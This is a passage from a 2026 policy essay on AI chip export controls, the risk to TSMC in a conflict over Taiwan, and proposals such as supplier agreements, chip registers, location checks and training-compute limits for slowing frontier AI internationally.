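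Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think Taiwan's protection comes from TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers. An invader couldn't run a captured fab without Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, whereas Japan could pump oil from the fields it captured in Indonesia during the Second World War. If TSMC could make everything it needed in Taiwan, they argue, its factories would give China a reason to invade. In their research on trade and conflict, they found that trade still deters war, but that the effect depends on what countries trade and whether anyone can replace it.

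This is a good reason to think China wouldn't invade to capture the fabs, but a weaker reason to think it wouldn't destroy them, since an attacker who only wants to stop the production of American chips doesn't need ASML's help afterwards.

### Would a big American lead give China a reason to attack?

Ben Thompson argued in February 2025 that chip controls could make an attack on TSMC more attractive. China has had good reasons to wait, because its military and industrial advantages over Taiwan and the United States grow each year. But waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States were about to develop AI that gave it a decisive military advantage. The chips behind that advantage would come from factories within easy range of Chinese missiles. Controls make the decision to attack easier, because China would lose less by destroying factories it can't buy from.

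He therefore wants China to depend on Taiwan. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei order its own chips from TSMC, while cutting off the machines China needs to make advanced chips itself. He accepts that this would speed up Chinese AI. In January 2026 he repeated the argument in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

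Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning in October 2026. He said that if the United States were far ahead in AI, Xi might decide to stop the Americans now because China might never catch up later, according to UDN's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球*. Palantir sells AI systems to the American military, so it benefits from concern about China. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Taiwan was an internal matter and that chip companies on both sides of the strait should cooperate more, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*.

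Sherry Hsiao argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. Its regulators are also considering banning Chinese companies from having their advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers, including TSMC. Hsiao reasons that China wouldn't be trying to do without TSMC if it wanted to seize the company for its chip production.

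The proposed ban mainly weakens Thompson's case for looser American controls. If Beijing won't let its companies depend on TSMC, loosening the controls can't do much to make them dependent, just as approving H200 sales put few of those chips into Chinese data centres. But as Thompson fears, a China that needs nothing from TSMC also loses less by destroying it.

Thompson's warning depends on Chinese leaders believing that the United States is about to gain a decisive lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it's unclear whether those leaders think artificial general intelligence is close. Chinese models are also only months behind, which gives Beijing less reason for such a desperate step. If tighter controls stretched the gap to years, as Anthropic hopes, Thompson's argument would be stronger.

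Destroying the fabs might also fail. American developers would keep their installed chips, so the attack would stop the United States from extending its lead but would not erase it. If those developers already had enough compute to build a decisive system, the attack would come too late. China also has less dangerous ways to pressure American technology companies, such as its export controls on rare earth metals and magnets.

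### What drives Beijing's decision?

China specialists mostly think politics and military risk matter more than chips in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the AI motive seriously, still call Taiwan's status fundamentally a political issue. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Xi has tied unification to his own legacy. But he may have reasons to wait, including a weak property market, high youth unemployment and doubts about whether his armed forces are ready.

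American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. Both judgements can be true, because a government can want the ability to invade without having decided to use it.

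The agencies expect Beijing to consider the readiness of its forces, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene, Focus Taiwan reported. They also said Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and could well fail. They mentioned semiconductors as something the United States could lose in a conflict, not as a reason for Beijing to start one. The Washington Times (2026) complained that the assessment played down the threat from China.

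Purges have reduced the commission that commands China's armed forces to Xi Jinping and the head of the party's main anti-corruption agency, according to Hõbepappel's *Where There Is No Will* (2026). The forces also haven't yet adopted the joint training they would need for a blockade or landing. Hõbepappel therefore considers an attack unlikely for now. But he adds that Xi may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack wasn't feasible and preferred to be ready by 2035. If so, Xi has lost someone who might have urged caution. Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst quoted by Improve the News, thinks the purges have ruled out an invasion for at least two years.

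Even so, China has kept up its preparations. It put more than 100 ships near Taiwan in late October and early November 2026, its largest naval deployment so far, and practised landings for several weeks on a beach facing the island. Xi said in November that unification must happen, though he also spoke of seeking a peaceful route, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026).

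Chip policy probably influences Beijing most by changing how likely Beijing thinks the United States is to intervene over Taiwan. Washington's commitment to Taiwan is older than TSMC, but the AI industry gives American companies a strong reason to want the island defended. Trump still supports Taiwan militarily while he negotiates with China over trade, minerals and AI. Infobae reports growing fear in Taipei that he will make the island's security part of a deal.

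China could also use a blockade, or the threat of one, to bargain for chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, to settle a crisis. In that case, the fabs would survive and AI development would continue at roughly its present pace, but China would have a larger share of the chips.

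## What would a slowdown without displacement require?

To slow AI everywhere, a limit would have to bind the leading developers in both the United States and China, and chip suppliers would have to keep developers in other countries from taking the leaders' place. No government has agreed to such a limit. Inspectors could partly check compliance today, but the technology that would make cheating hardest is years from widespread use.

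Each channel of displacement closes under a different condition.

| Channel | What would have to be true to close it |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone can account for every advanced chip from the factory to the scrapheap |
| Relocation | The same limit applies wherever a developer owns or rents chips |
| Substitution | The limit covers chips from any supply chain, and tightens as methods improve |
| Entry | Suppliers refuse large numbers of chips to countries outside the agreement |
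| Reallocation | Every buyer faces the limit, so chips denied to one developer can't speed up another |

### Why one country can't do it alone

A measure aimed only at China leaves reallocation open, so it wouldn't slow the American leaders even if Washington stopped all smuggling and renting.

A limit that applied only in the United States would bind most of the leading developers, but Chinese ones could carry on. How much this matters depends on how far they rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that Americans have already proved and pick up ideas that leak out of American companies, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

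ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead. The earlier formula supports this for a mild limit, since losing half their compute would set American developers back by about five months. But under a long American limit, Chinese developers would eventually reach the frontier, which would then advance at their pace, probably a slower one.

Washington could combine a domestic limit with strict export controls. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that this might make a treaty unnecessary in the short term, as long as very strong security also kept other countries from stealing American models. This combination would come closest to slowing the frontier without China's consent, but it would fail once China had enough chips of its own.

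A single company has even less room to act. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

### Four proposals

| Proposal | Who must agree | What someone checks | Readiness | Main channels left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
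| Supplier agreement | The few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Whether a buyer's country follows shared AI rules | Export controls exist, but the shared rules and agency don't | Reallocation to members, substitution by outsiders |
| Chip register and concentrated sites | Chipmakers, large buyers and their governments | Who holds each chip, and where | A few years for a register | Renting, chips made elsewhere |
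| Location checks | The United States, for American chips | Where each chip is | Software versions are nearly ready | Renting, chips made elsewhere |
| Limit on training runs | At least the United States and China | Whether data centres are hiding a large run | Inspections now, secure meters in the 2030s | Substitution by better methods |

### An agreement among chip suppliers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that follow shared rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a new International AI Agency that would write the rules and check compliance. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The rules could require developers to assess the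 risks before a large training run, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them.

He would build the agreement in four phases. Companies would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a register. Auditors would then check suppliers at random for missing chips. Later chips would carry security hardware that could confirm their location or restrict how they connect to one another. In the last phase, members would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency.

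Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part at first. Belfield thinks they would want to stop a "compute haven" from undercutting their rules, as a tax haven undercuts taxes. Other countries would join to keep their access to chips. He argues that they couldn't rely on stockpiles instead, because chips go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's use of chips bought before the controls suggests that a stockpile can still help for a few years.

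The agreement would close the entry channel better than any existing measure. A Gulf state that wanted to host a frontier developer would have to accept the same rules as everyone else. But other members could buy any chips withheld from a country that refused, so the agreement would slow frontier AI only if the shared rules themselves slowed developers.

A slowdown would be much harder to enforce against the United States than against a small importer, because the United States already has most of the chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or tools, but all four rely on the United States for their defence. American developers would slow down only if their own government wanted them to.

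Belfield lists the main drawbacks himself. Countries left out would have a reason to smuggle chips, train with less compute or build their own supply chains. Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent a system that allowed only some countries to have advanced chips. China might see it as hostile, although, unlike current controls, it would offer China a way to regain access. He expects the United States and its allies to start without China.

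### Registers and concentrated sites

A register of chips would help with almost any limit, because inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know it exists. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Reports from TSMC would be especially useful, since it also makes chips for designers that aren't on the list, such as AMD.

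*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to use. A register of chips needs engineering work but no new science. Inspectors would also have to find the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that developers and cloud companies have already installed. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare their chips, and that inspectors then count them and install security cameras to make sure none are removed.

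A register of owners wouldn't show who uses the chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, a register would still have listed xAI as the owner. To close the relocation channel, data centres would also have to report their large customers. Chips that Huawei orders from SMIC would be missing from the register unless China took part.

Checking is easier when the chips are in fewer places. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could run frontier training as a joint project at a few heavily guarded sites. But a project that pooled the chips of several leading developers could train larger models than any of them could alone, so it could speed AI up unless there were a limit on what it trained.

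Developers could also try to hide a training run by splitting it between data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. At 40% of their top speed, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's control on model weights. Ten such centres could do it in about two months if they lost no time exchanging data. According to Ansari, companies have so far used slow, long-distance connections to train only much smaller models, of up to about 10 billion parameters. Even so, inspectors would probably have to watch fairly small data centres too.

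### Chips that report where they are

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the chip's reply within five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy.

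Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. The main weakness is that a chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Protecting keys against a government with physical access to the chips will take more research.

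The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced American AI chips abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

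That month the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could comply, though he told MIT Technology Review that the company never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It has become harder to argue that tracking can't work since Nvidia announced that smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits.

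By early December congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland describes a fairly flexible requirement that exporters either track the chips' location or monitor their inventory. Infobae reports that inspections and sworn statements from companies would also count. Signals from the chip are the hardest of these to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the cheapest. If exporters may choose sworn statements, the law could curb smuggling much less than its supporters hope.

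Even a perfect location check would not prevent most of the displacement in Southeast Asia, because a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the same package, includes separate provisions against such rentals. Location checks also can't switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. Chinese officials already suspected hidden functions in Nvidia's H20, so a chip that needed American permission to work would give them a much stronger reason to avoid American chips.

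### A limit on large training runs

An international limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train one model could slow American and Chinese developers alike, and buying or renting more chips wouldn't let anyone exceed it legally. The United States and China would both have to agree to it, along with any other country that could host a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart set out how two governments could check each other. They would first locate the AI chips and rule out data centres that couldn't support a large training run. Each remaining centre would record its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work to check the record. The reruns would take place at a site both governments trusted, so that neither could steal the other's methods. The centre would then have to show that its chips' unexplained time was too short for a forbidden run.

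How hard it is to check a limit on training compute depends heavily on where governments set it. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their top speed. American data centres have the equivalent of about 14 million H100s, so the run would use less than 0.06% of their annual capacity, and inspectors could easily miss it. A run a hundred times as large would use almost 6% and be much harder to hide. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so the same two runs would use 0.4% and 40% of its capacity. Governments can therefore check a high limit more reliably, though it stops fewer models.

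Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Each group could answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but the groups would struggle to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But Ansari calls the idea of building such restrictions into the chips themselves speculative, partly because methods for training over slow connections keep improving.

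The strongest check would be a secure meter inside each chip that counted its operations. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get enough of these chips into use. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think one design could be faster, because engineers could develop and test a tamper-resistant processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Without such hardware, governments would have to give inspectors more access to their data centres.

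A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If better algorithms make compute 3.5 times as effective each year, then after two years developers could get 12 times as much from the same number of operations. Ansari lists other ways around a limit on training. A developer can improve an existing model with many smaller runs, train a model on the outputs of a larger one, enlarge a model after its first training, or let a model use more compute when it answers. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and extend it to some of these methods, and each extension would require more intrusive checks.

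### Does concentrated supply make an agreement easier?

Governments can agree on and enforce a limit more easily while a few companies make AI chips and two countries, the United States and China, hold most of them. Scher and Thiergart argue that centralising compute, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. Belfield compares chips with the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, and finds that each of those goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

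The controls may also shorten the period in which a concentrated supply chain makes an agreement practical, by pushing China to build its own. Ansari warns that this concentration could fade before the best verification technology is ready. Huawei's small output makes that unlikely before 2030, but secure meters might not be common until 2032 to 2034, when Chinese output could matter much more. Governments that wait for ideal technology could therefore miss the period in which an agreement is practical.

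China's own chip factories are a smaller obstacle if China joins the agreement. Any training limit would require it to let inspectors into its data centres, and those inspectors could visit its fabs too. Advanced fabs are also hard to hide, and Ansari cites an assessment that governments can already monitor the construction of new ones. Chinese chipmaking would most damage an agreement that left China out, because foreign suppliers would have little left to withhold from it.

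The effect on trust is harder to judge. The limit on Chinese rentals came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the meeting was still warm. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who considers progress much easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls. So the controls haven't prevented talks, but they may limit what the talks can achieve. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit, though China would want that less as its own chips improved.

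### What nuclear supplier controls achieved

The closest precedent is the control of nuclear exports, on which Belfield modelled his proposal. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can check its use. India never signed, and it used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

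The loss of foreign supplies seriously delayed India's nuclear power programme. India had planned for 10 gigawatts by 2000 and had less than 3, though shortages of money and poor management contributed. But it finished a reactor that Canadian engineers had left incomplete and built more to a similar design. By the time it tested weapons again in 1998, it had a domestic nuclear industry largely outside international inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in 2008, although it still hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

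In 1978 France withdrew from a deal to supply Pakistan with a plant for extracting plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on a different method, enriching uranium, with stolen centrifuge designs and parts it bought from European companies. It could build a bomb by the late 1980s, about 15 years after its programme began.

Supplier controls therefore imposed delays of years, and sometimes more than a decade, on countries determined to get round them. Chip controls could work better in one respect. A country needs only a few kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, so a small leak can defeat nuclear controls. A frontier developer needs more compute every year, so a few thousand smuggled chips won't keep it at the frontier for long. But a developer can copy an open-weight model by downloading it, which is impossible with a bomb.

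Nuclear export rules also did little to restrain the countries already ahead. The combined US and Soviet warhead stockpile grew until the mid-1980s, and later reductions came largely through separate treaties between the two countries. Inspection also took time to develop, and Belfield notes that the IAEA didn't have its model inspection agreement until about 13 years after its founding. Early arms treaties relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are training.

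### How far had joint pacing got by December 2026?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development later, but doesn't propose a limit or a date. One copy has 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

On 12 September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

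Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants Congress to consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The government could also block models it judged unsafe. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

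On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to write rules that big companies can afford and smaller ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

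Amodei's waiting period would bind American rivals equally, so a developer that waited wouldn't lose ground to them. At 60 to 90 days per model, the delay would also be shorter than China's present lag. But it would apply only to companies under American law, and they could use the wait to collect more chips or prepare the next run.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk. In September they announced a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing AI (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Shared testing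 methods could eventually help inspectors, but they don't restrict what anyone builds.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said this wouldn't affect their competition in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

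His opposition is currently a bigger obstacle than verification. Inspectors could start counting chips in the largest data centres with existing technology, but both governments would have to let them in. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nothing they have announced would limit the size of a training run or the number of chips either country may use.
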